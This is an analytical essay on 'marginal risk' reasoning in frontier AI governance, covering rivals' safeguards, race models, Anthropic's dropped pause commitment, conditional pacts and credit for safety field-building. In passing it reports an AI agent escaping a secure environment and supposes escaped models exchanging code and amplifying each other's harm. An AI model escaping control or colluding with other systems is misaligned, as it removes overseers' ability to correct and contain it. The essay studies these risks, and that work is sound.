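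The remaining condition is that attackers gain nothing by using the two models together. GovAI thinks this is unlikely to hold, and cites a 2024 paper by Jones and co-authors on combining models. For example, suppose an attack has two difficult steps. One model gives its user a 50% chance of completing the first step and a 10% chance of completing the second, and the other model gives 10% and 50%. An attacker with either model alone succeeds 5% of the time, while one who uses the better model for each step succeeds 25% of the time. The first unguarded model raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points and the second by another 20, although the two are equally dangerous on their own.

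A developer also has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous and as poorly protected as it seems. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 its stronger ASL-3 protections because it couldn't yet rule out that the model needed them. Judging someone else's model is harder. Rivals may exaggerate what their models can do or keep some safeguards secret, and either would make relaxing the developer's own safeguards look safer than it is.

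Even an unbiased assessment could mislead if few rival models are both dangerous and unguarded. Suppose that one in ten of the models a company examines fits that description, and that the company judges each model correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 models, it would correctly identify eight of the ten unguarded ones and wrongly flag 18 of the other 90. Fewer than a third of the 26 models it could cite as a reason to relax its own safeguards would actually be dangerous and unguarded. OpenAI's demand for rigorous confirmation is therefore essential, but difficult to meet.

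### Open-weight models

The case for relaxing safeguards is strongest when the rival model's weights are public. Its developer can't recall the copies, so the model will remain available.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, seems to partly accept this reasoning. According to GovAI, the Code appears to allow developers to compare their models with open ones when choosing security measures. It is less clear whether they may do so for safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

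An equally capable open model could justify weaker protection against theft of a model's weights without justifying weaker refusals. Someone capable of stealing the weights could presumably run the open model instead, so preventing the theft would prevent little harm. But many people who ask a chatbot for dangerous help may lack the skill or hardware to run an open model, and some of them will give up if the chatbot refuses.

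The existence of an open model also can't justify weaker protection for a more capable model, because a thief who stole the more capable one would gain capabilities that no downloadable model provides.

The developer who releases the open model first should count the risk added by other companies' reactions. Suppose the release adds 2 units of risk directly, and five other companies cite it as a reason to relax their safeguards, each adding 0.3. If those companies would otherwise have stayed strict, the release added 3.5 units in total. Meta considers benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release models below its critical threshold, and GovAI warns that Meta's decisions could lead other companies to relax their safeguards. Each of the five companies can still be responsible for its own 0.3, because the total measures the release's effects and doesn't divide blame.

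### Accidents and loss of control

Displacement matters much less when the harm comes from ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot has 200 million users, and its developer relaxes the safeguards that stop it from giving dangerous health advice. If serious harm rises from one case per million users to three, the change adds 400 cases, however many people a rival's chatbot has already harmed. Total harm would stay the same only if those users would otherwise have switched to something equally dangerous.

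GovAI similarly argues that it is hard to imagine an aviation regulator letting an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The analogy works for accidents but not for misuse, because malicious users may seek out a more dangerous model, while passengers have no reason to seek out a more dangerous airline. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, under a principle known by its French initials as GAMAB, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. The AI companies instead compare themselves with a less careful rival.

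Loss of control is closer to an accident than to misuse. An AI system that escapes its developer doesn't need an attacker to choose it, so each additional dangerous system is another chance for something to go wrong. If three developers each have an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is

1 − (1 − p)³,

and the third developer adds p × (1 − p)², the chance that it causes a catastrophe and the other two do not.

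| Each developer's risk | Total with two | Total with three | Added by the third (points) | Average share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99% | 2.97% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 19.0% | 27.1% | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| 30% | 51.0% | 65.7% | 14.7 | 21.9 |
| 90% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9 | 33.3 |

If three developers each pose an independent 1% risk, the total risk is 2.97%, and removing one developer cuts it by almost exactly a third. The existence of two other developers therefore doesn't make any one developer's contribution negligible. If a total risk of 2.97% is intolerable, a risk a third that size is hardly tolerable.

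In the last row, three developers are each 90% likely to cause a catastrophe, yet each adds only 0.9 percentage points of risk, slightly less than developers whose risk is 1%. Their marginal risk is small because the other two already make a catastrophe almost certain.

The same thing happens if only the first developer to succeed matters. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone. The first to succeed has a 10% chance of making its system safe, and a safe system would prevent later disasters. If the system is unsafe, everyone dies. The risk is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% with one developer, 0.96 × 0.9 = 86.4% with two and 0.992 × 0.9 = 89.28% with three.

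The third developer adds 2.88 points. Because the three are alike, each, including the one that started first, can truthfully claim that withdrawing alone would reduce the risk by only 2.88 points, even though it would fall by 89.28 points if all three withdrew. The 2.88 figure assumes that the other two would not change their behaviour, so it leaves out any effect one withdrawal might have on the chance of an agreement between them.

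### Failures with a common cause

Real developers use similar methods, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. Suppose each developer still has a 1% risk, but all of it comes from a possible flaw in a training method that the three share. Then either all three fail or none does, so the total risk stays at 1% and the third developer adds nothing. If only half of each developer's risk comes from the shared flaw, the total is about 2% and the third adds about half a percentage point.

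For a given individual risk, shared flaws lower both the total and the marginal figure, so someone who assumes independence will overestimate both. But a developer whose marginal risk is zero for this reason has still built an unsafe system, with the same 1% chance of disaster as the others. The three companies could remove that risk by changing the method together, or one could find a fix that the other two adopt.

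Systems can also make one another more dangerous. GovAI suggests that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies, or accidentally amplify one another's harmful behaviour. Two escapes could then do more than twice the damage of one, and a third developer could add more than its average share of the risk. There is little evidence about how likely this is, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that the first dangerous system does nearly all the harm.

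A marginal figure near zero could therefore mean that a model is harmless, that its risk duplicates a rival's, or that disaster is almost certain even without it. Readers need the total risk to tell these cases apart.

### Who decides that the addition is small?

GovAI's main objection is that letting developers judge their models' risk against competitors' models allows the least responsible developer to set the standard for everyone. One company weakens its safeguards, others follow to stay competitive, and each can cite the others as justification. Small increases in risk can also add up, as they do when a developer compares each release only with the one before.

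OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer only partly prevents companies from lowering their safeguards in response to one another. Two companies can't each be more protective than the other, so companies that made this promise couldn't continue the cycle indefinitely. But they could all drop to just above the level of the least protective developer, and drop again if that developer did. The promise not to meaningfully increase overall risk is stronger. If OpenAI applied it strictly, it could rarely use the clause, because its model would have to displace almost as much risk from rival models as it added.

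Relaxing safeguards in those rare cases has some merit. If every attacker could get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards would inconvenience legitimate biologists and stop nobody. GovAI accepts that it seems reasonable to scale back measures that don't make the world appreciably safer. But a company that saves money by relaxing its safeguards has an interest in concluding that they make little difference.

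Anthropic's policy contains several checks on this kind of reasoning. The company must acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the total risk from all companies' models. If it judges that the risk across the industry is high and relies partly on marginal analysis to go ahead, it must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

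Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve its Risk Reports. If marginal analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must also approve the report explicitly.

These rules are better than a bare statement that the marginal risk is small, but the definition they rely on has a weakness. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic and a rival may each see the other's system as unavoidable. If both companies reason this way, each treats as fixed a risk that they could reduce together.

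Neither of Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports seems to have depended on such analysis. In February Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low, and the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It said both ratings held for marginal as well as absolute risk. It concluded that the benefits of its work justified these low risks, and added that it might have to rely more on the argument about benefits if the risks rose.

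According to Mowshowitz's review, the August report also covers both kinds of risk, and rates the risks from misalignment, automated research and biological weapons as low. The extra requirements apply only when the industry-wide risk is high, so ratings like these wouldn't trigger them.

Much therefore depends on the ratings, which Anthropic produces itself. METR (2026) reviewed the February section on automated research and concluded that it didn't adequately support its rating. Mowshowitz reports that by August Anthropic had retroactively raised one February assessment from very low to low. The change was small, and Anthropic deserves credit for admitting it, but it shows how uncertain the original rating was.

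Anthropic has also changed its thresholds. The one for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but it now covers only models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. In the August report, Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold.

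Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about. That may be true, since a model can help an expert significantly without replacing one. But outsiders can't easily tell a better definition from a convenient one when the same company writes the threshold, tests the models against it and benefits from the result. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

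An outside review would help. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request one since April 2026, but didn't for the August report. The trust's approval of marginal analysis is also a safeguard only if Anthropic first concludes that the total risk is high.

### When a court has to decide

If several models contribute to a harm, their developers may make the same argument to a judge. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct, which is a last-in test. GovAI describes a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines over a career, where exposure at any two was enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company can say that the worker would have fallen ill even if it had provided protection. Any three of them could say so together, because exposure at the other two would have been enough. At least four companies would have had to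 protect the worker to prevent the disease.

Some courts would hold all the companies liable anyway. American courts have long done so when two fires merge and either alone would have destroyed a house. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed workers with mesothelioma to sue any employer that had wrongly exposed them to asbestos and materially increased their risk. *Fairchild* differs from the fire cases because nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the disease, whereas each fire was known to be enough. The but-for test would have excused every defendant in both kinds of case.

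Courts then have to decide how much each defendant owes. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed that rule for mesothelioma within months, letting a victim recover full damages from any one responsible employer, which could then seek contributions from the others. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about a harmful drug, California's Supreme Court used average shares, allowing liability in proportion to each manufacturer's share of the market. Making each defendant liable for the full amount doesn't double count the harm, because the victim can collect only once.

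GovAI suggests that similar rules could apply to AI developers, for example if people used several models to make fake sexual images of the same person. A developer that had introduced safeguards and later weakened them because of a rival would have an especially weak defense, since it could hardly claim that it hadn't foreseen the risk. Such liability would give developers a reason to keep their safeguards even when displacement was nearly complete. It would work much less well for the catastrophes that the safety frameworks mainly address, because no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

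## Does "someone else will build it" justify joining an AI race?

A company that has not yet built a dangerous model can argue that it should start because its rivals will build one anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams described the classic case of this reasoning in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry, small children and poor health, and he can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the colleague replies that refusing won't close the laboratory, and that the job would go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

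If only consequences count, George should take the job, since his family would gain and the weapons research would go more slowly. Bernard Williams thought that many people would doubt that answer and that nobody should find it obvious. He argued that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and that George loses his integrity if he must drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make it useful to do so. Williams doesn't dispute the colleague's comparison of outcomes, but he denies that it settles what George should do.

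AI companies usually defend themselves on the arithmetic. Their case goes like this:

1. Other companies will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. If we take part, we can make the outcome safer, by taking business from less careful companies and by influencing the rest.
3. Therefore the risk is lower if we join.

On this view, a careful company that stays out avoids complicity but leaves everyone else worse off. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the claim in explicitly marginal terms in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that the founders thought they could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which Anthropic didn't exist.

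The argument is weaker for an AI lab than for George, for two reasons. The weapons laboratory has one vacancy, so George displaces the zealot completely, whereas a new AI lab adds a competitor and may displace very little. George also does good by being worse at the job than the zealot, but a frontier lab can't do the same because it has to work about as fast as its rivals to keep its customers and influence.

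### Four effects of joining

The net effect of joining on the total risk has four parts:

change in risk = R − D + A − S.

R is the risk from the new lab's own systems. D is the risk the lab displaces by taking customers, staff or chips from rivals, who then do less. A is the risk it adds by helping or provoking rivals to build faster. S is the risk it removes by making other people's systems safer, through research, example or advice to governments. Suppose the risk of catastrophe without the lab is 22%, R is 3 percentage points, D is 2, A is 2 and S is 4. Joining then lowers the risk to 21%. If S were 2 instead of 4, joining would raise it to 23%.

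Companies have the most evidence about R, though they collect most of it themselves. Anthropic still rated its models' risks as low in August 2026, but Axios reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of the unreleased Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models' capabilities.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of D. The February Risk Report's section on the benefits of Anthropic being a frontier company doesn't list displacing riskier rivals. Some of a new lab's customers would otherwise have bought from a rival, but others would have bought nothing, just as a new mine's coal only partly replaces other coal.

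In its February report, Anthropic is unusually frank about A and names three ways in which it may speed up other developers. They can train their models on Claude's outputs, which Anthropic's terms forbid. They can learn Anthropic's methods from leaks or by studying its models. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment to the whole industry and increases the supply of computing power. Anthropic calls this a meaningful caveat to its low ratings, because the developers it speeds up may not have comparable safeguards.

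The report doesn't say whether acceleration is bad overall. Acceleration leaves less time for governments to respond and for research on models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous. But it may also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and make it more likely that the most advanced AI comes from today's training methods, which Anthropic considers safer than some alternatives. Acceleration could also bring such AI while computing hardware is scarcer than it would be later, which would limit how fast AI then progresses.

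Seven months later, Amodei was much less neutral. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for safety research. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much. Even if he is right about that, his argument implies that speeding up rivals now is harmful, so A should count heavily against any company at the frontier.

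S has to outweigh the rest, and it is the hardest to measure. Anthropic argues that a competitive company can find ways to make safety measures cheap enough for others to copy, and that policymakers listen to a company with leading models. As evidence, it cites published methods for training and auditing models, its support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and its safety framework, the first from any company. Williams and Freund, in the GovAI blog post *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, which in turn shaped laws in California, New York and the EU.

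That is evidence of influence, but it doesn't show how much safer the world is as a result. Governments were also pressing companies to write such frameworks, notably at a summit in Seoul in 2024, so some of the 11 would probably have written one anyway. Anthropic's list also mixes risk reduction with benefits that may help to justify a risk but don't lower it, such as discounts of 70 to 75% for nonprofits.

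Amodei describes a more specific mechanism, which he calls a race to the top. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that after a few people have done this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This anecdote comes from an interested party, but it is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers.

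The same essay concedes that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field, and that a company that is behind can still drive a race to the top to some extent. The critic Zvi Mowshowitz builds on that concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), arguing that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that this is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Joining the race and leading it are therefore separate decisions. A lab in second place might get most of S with less of A, in which case moving into first place could raise the risk even if joining had lowered it.

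### Four labs

The four terms describe one lab's effect with its rivals' decisions held fixed. Now suppose that four similar labs are each deciding whether to race. The figures are invented:

| Labs racing | Risk of catastrophe | Change if one more joins (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | +10 |
| 1 | 12% | +8 |
| 2 | 20% | +2 |
| 3 | 22% | −1 |
| 4 | 21% | |

The fourth lab might lower the risk because its safety research helps the other three labs as well as itself. Because the labs are alike, each can truthfully say that, given the other three, its taking part lowers the risk from 22% to 21%. Yet together they raise it from 2% to 21%. Their marginal contributions sum to −4 percentage points, while their collective effect is +19. Dividing the increase equally would assign each lab 4.75 points, which describes what the group did more fairly but doesn't help a lab that is deciding alone whether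 to quit.

If the labs care only about the total risk, both extremes are stable. None wants to leave when all four race, and none wants to start when nobody does. A lab that isn't sure which situation it is in should hesitate. Suppose it thinks that the other three will all race, with probability p, or will all abstain. Joining changes the expected risk by

−p + 10 × (1 − p)

points, so it lowers the risk only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. "Someone else will build it" has to be close to certain here, because being wrong costs ten times as much as being right gains.

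The marginal figure also omits any effect on the chance of an agreement. Suppose the four labs will never agree to stop while all of them are racing, but the other three might if the fourth stayed out. An agreement would cut the risk from 22% to 2%, so staying out is the better choice if the chance of one is above 5%. Joining could instead be better if the lab could bring about an agreement only from inside the race. With a 10% chance of doing so, joining would lower the expected risk to about 19%.

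News reports often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the others do, though all would be better off if nobody raced. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term for labs that would be safer slowing down together but fear losing commercially and strategically if they slow down alone. In the table, a lab that cares only about risk wouldn't start a race, so the table doesn't describe a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes one if each lab also values the profit and prestige of racing as much as, say, a 12-point cut in the risk. Every lab then prefers to race in every row, although all four would still prefer that nobody raced.

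Labs that care only about the total risk need to know that the others will hold back. Labs in a prisoner's dilemma also need penalties, because they would cheat even if they knew the others would hold back. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry can regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. The company was preparing to go public and reportedly told investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. With that much money at stake, it seems safer to assume a prisoner's dilemma, even if every founder is sincere.

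### Racing to the precipice

In the table, each lab's carefulness is fixed, but competition can make labs less careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

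A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows all the capabilities, and the best team leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That is worth doing if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, the value of letting the leader win. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that its rival won't undercut, which is

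s = Δ/e,

or 1 if Δ is larger than e. A comfortable lead pays for precautions, and a close race removes them. If teams know only their own capability, each chooses c/(1 + e(n − 1)). If they don't know even that, each chooses μ/(en). (Both are also capped at 1.)

These are the resulting risks of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 4, so that skill matters a good deal more than cutting corners:

| Teams | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
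|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 32% |
| 4 | 0% | 20% | 39% |
| 10 | 60% | 64% | 65% |

More teams and more information both raise the risk. More teams make it more likely that someone is close behind the leader, and a team that knows how close the race is can cut its precautions to match. A fourth team that knows everyone's capabilities adds 7 points to the risk here, instead of removing 1.

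Extra teams don't always increase the risk. If e is only 0.05, μ is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 37% to 31%. The best of five teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of two, so it can take more precautions, and teams with such a low e hardly mind losing. A company that joins the race purely for safety should have an e close to 0 and be content to see a careful rival win. One could check this by watching what the company does when a careful rival pulls ahead.

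The model leaves out much of what defenders of joining rely on. Its teams can't publish research that makes other teams safer, so S is zero by assumption. They also can't make agreements, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The model therefore doesn't refute the case for joining, but it does show that a joiner may make its rivals less careful as well as faster, a harm that the case often omits.

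### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic said it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 because of a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused alone, it argued, careless developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. In the four-lab case, such a pause would move the figure from 21% back to 22%. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

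Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, defended the change at length. He argued, among other things, that the old policy gave Anthropic's staff an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive measures or even a pause. He also said that the strictest security standards weren't currently achievable, and that sufficient regulation didn't look likely. By his account, he had always expected commitments like these to work mainly by leading to regulation, and had never meant them to make one company stop while the others carried on.

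Many people had understood the policy differently. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and didn't correct that impression, although a footnote had always contained an escape clause. They say Anthropic's default has changed from strict measures that it could relax to weaker ones that it may tighten. For example, Anthropic had committed to protecting against theft by a well-resourced state, and now lists that protection among its recommendations for the industry.

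Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later changed their minds. They think Anthropic had to either keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. Using the clause would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't, so they prefer that it dropped the promise openly. They also value the new Risk Reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses only internally.

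But they think Anthropic is now more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent. If that happens, part of S becomes negative, because a company influential enough to spread good practices can also spread weaker ones. They also complain that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, and could at least have promised to spend a minimum amount on safety.

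They also point out that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved others to act. Anthropic gives this little weight in its reasoning. On the four-lab figures, a lone pause makes the outcome 1 point worse, so it is worthwhile if it creates a more than 5% chance that the other labs will agree to stop. A company that calls the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and then announces that it will carry on is unlikely to have the same effect.

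Anthropic has since moved closer to its critics' position. In April it amended the policy to say that it might pause even when the policy didn't require a pause. In June, according to Axios, it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

### Promises that depend on other labs

A lab that would lose too much by stopping alone can promise to stop if the others do. If they keep racing, it doesn't fall behind by having made the promise, because it keeps racing too. If all four labs in the table make this promise and keep it, the risk falls from 21% to 2%.

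If each lab promises to hold back only once the others have, however, all four can keep their promises and still race forever. An agreement that binds its signatories once enough labs have signed works better, and many treaties are written this way. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs 44 named countries to ratify it, and it has never taken effect because some of them haven't. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 countries, including enough industrialised ones to cover 55% of that group's 1990 emissions, so it was able to take effect in 2005 without the United States. In the four-lab example, a pact of three labs would cut the risk to 12% even if the fourth kept racing, while a pact of two would leave it at 20%, hardly better than no pact.

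OpenAI's 2018 charter made an early conditional promise that if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Anthropic promises to meet a strict standard when it has a clear lead, and to match its competitors when all of them are careful, but both promises apply only to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Under a third promise, if a rival uses a single safety measure to better effect and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

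The promise to match careful rivals has the same weakness as the looser wording: if every company adopted it, each could wait for the others to act first. The promise about a clear lead is stronger because it requires the leading company to act first, but a company in a close race would never have to keep it.

In 2026 the companies began to discuss something closer to a joint promise. In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international way of slowing AI development. According to The Decoder, the statement calls for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause, and describes every company and country as under pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed it. By September Pachocki was writing that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at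 maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that labs would agree on the limits together, loosen them as safety methods improved, and pass each one only after showing they had adequate safeguards. This is in effect the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped, except that all labs would make it together.

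OpenAI suggests using perplexity to decide when a model has reached a limit. A language model gives each possible next word (strictly, each piece of text) a probability. If it gave the words that actually followed the probabilities p₁, …, p_N, its loss is

L = −(1/N) · (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N),

and its perplexity is e to the power L. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower scores are better, so a limit would be a floor below which labs agree not to go.

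Anthropic replied four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures "in kind" and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Loss measures only the earlier stage, so a lab could stop exactly at the limit and still make its models more capable.

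This is a serious objection to using perplexity alone, but not to having limits. The proposal has larger gaps. As Constantin points out, it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs comply, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. If the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, the last two matter most. Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees would help with checking, and Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to do the same. He also says some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

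Pachocki acknowledged that publishing such figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, praises OpenAI for publishing them anyway. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing where rivals stand is the most dangerous condition, because teams that can see the race is close cut their precautions. But labs can't keep an agreement they have no way to check. Sharing data therefore makes sense as part of an agreement, but could make the race more dangerous if labs never reach one.

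Some evidence suggests that the labs would behave differently under an agreement to coordinate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic says it would expect these numbers to change if labs coordinated. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a secure environment, and that the pause did hurt its competitive position. This shows that a company can stop temporarily, but not that it would keep a long agreement.

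### Rivals who would not stop

The hardest case for any pact is a rival that refuses to join or can't be trusted. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give the lead to China, whose open-weight models are closing the gap. OpenAI says in a policy statement that it expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become widely available. Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

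Suppose one of the four labs will race whatever the others do. If the other three stop, the risk is 12% on the table's figures, still much lower than the 21% if all four race. But the table assumes that the labs are alike. If the lab that won't stop is so careless, or its government so dangerous, that the risk is 35% when it races alone, the other three do better to race. The argument from foreign rivals therefore depends on how bad it would be if only they built the technology, not just on whether they would build it.

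The argument also depends on how fast rivals would advance alone. Anthropic's account of acceleration implies that some rivals advance partly by copying the leaders. If half of a rival's progress comes from copying new American models, a six-month halt would shorten the leaders' lead by about three months instead of six, once the rival has caught up with what is already available. A country with a large lead can use part of it for safety and still stay ahead. Amodei's plan relies on such a lead. He wants democracies to slow down together while restricting chip exports to China, and to seek whatever agreement with China they can verify.

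A slower race of this kind is consistent with believing that someone else will build the technology, but a promise to stop for good is harder to reconcile with that belief. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. If rivals would continue anyway, then by the companies' usual reasoning, a company that stopped would only lose its influence. The promises make sense if stopping might persuade others to stop, or if a company has a special responsibility for what it builds itself, as Bernard Williams thought George did for his own actions.

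## How much credit can AI safety work claim?

In the calculation for joining an AI race, S was the risk a lab removes by making other people's systems safer. Many organisations outside the labs also try to reduce risk this way, mostly by bringing people into safety research, and several of them usually influence each person's career.

Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at the large AI safety funder Coefficient Giving, describes one such career in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Someone handed Marius Hobbhahn the book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. In 2022 he began doing safety research on the side with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. In early 2023 he joined MATS, a research fellowship, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, quotes him as saying that Apollo "would counterfactually not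 exist without MATS". The fund and the person who gave him the book might be able to make the same claim.

For example, suppose a researcher named Maya takes an introductory course, completes a fellowship and receives a grant before a lab hires her. Her research is worth $1 million to a funder. The costs below include money spent on participants who never became researchers.

| Organisation | Cost | Claim if all four were necessary | Claim per dollar | Chance she would have made it anyway | Claim with other routes |
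|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | 10 | 70% | $300,000 |
| Fellowship | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | 3.3 | 60% | $400,000 |
| Grant | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | 5 | 85% | $150,000 |
| Lab | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | 1.7 | 90% | $100,000 |

If Maya would have left the field had any one of the four organisations been missing, each can truthfully claim her whole career. A funder who adds up the claims will believe that $1.2 million bought $4 million worth of research, when it bought only $1 million worth, a loss of $200,000. Dividing each claim by the organisation's own budget doesn't help, because all four ratios are above 1 even though the four together lose money. Since every claim is the same size, the ratios also rank the organisations only by how little they spent. A funder who follows that ranking will pay for more courses, whose graduates then can't find a fellowship.

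*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that the individual claims are correct and the mistake is adding them together. That is right, but the funder still has to decide what to fund. If the other three organisations will do their part whatever happens, $300,000 for the fellowship buys $1 million of research. If the funder pays for all four, the programme isn't worth it. If the other three would spend their money only because the fellowship exists, the cost of the fellowship should include what that money could have done elsewhere.

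In practice, people often have another way into the field. Maya might have found a different course, or worked without the grant. The last column of the table allows for this, and its claims add up to $950,000, slightly less than the $1 million her research is worth. Being close to that value doesn't make the claims correct, because with other percentages they could add up to far more or far less and be just as accurate.

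The lab now seems to pay $600,000 for $100,000 of value, but the hire costs the field only about $60,000. In the 90% of cases where another lab would have hired Maya, that lab keeps its $600,000, so the hire saves other labs $540,000 on average. An evaluator who adjusts the benefit for what would have happened otherwise has to adjust the cost in the same way.

### Leverage and funging

Charity evaluators have names for these effects on other people's money. Leverage means drawing in money that would have gone elsewhere. Funging (from "fungible") means replacing money that someone else would have given anyway. If a donor gives M, draws in L and replaces F, the effect, measured in dollars' worth of the project, is

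M + L × (1 − a) − F × (1 − b).

Here a is the good that a dollar of the drawn-in money would have done in its old use, compared with a dollar spent on the project. b is the good that a dollar of the replaced money does in its new use, measured in the same units.

The essay's example of funging is a bednet charity that puts $1 million into a distribution for which DFID, then Britain's aid department, would otherwise have paid $500,000. If DFID spends its money on something half as useful as nets, the charity's effect is equivalent to $750,000 spent on nets. If DFID finds something twice as useful, the effect is equivalent to $1.5 million, so displacing another funder can increase a donation's impact.

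Leverage can also increase or reduce impact. The $400,000 that the Against Malaria Foundation attracted from the Gates Foundation raised its effect from $1 million to $1.2 million, assuming the Gates money would have done half as much good elsewhere. If that money would have done one and a half times as much good elsewhere, the effect would have been only $800,000. A commenter on the essay gives the example of a matching offer that draws other donors away from a better charity, which the person making the offer should count as harm.

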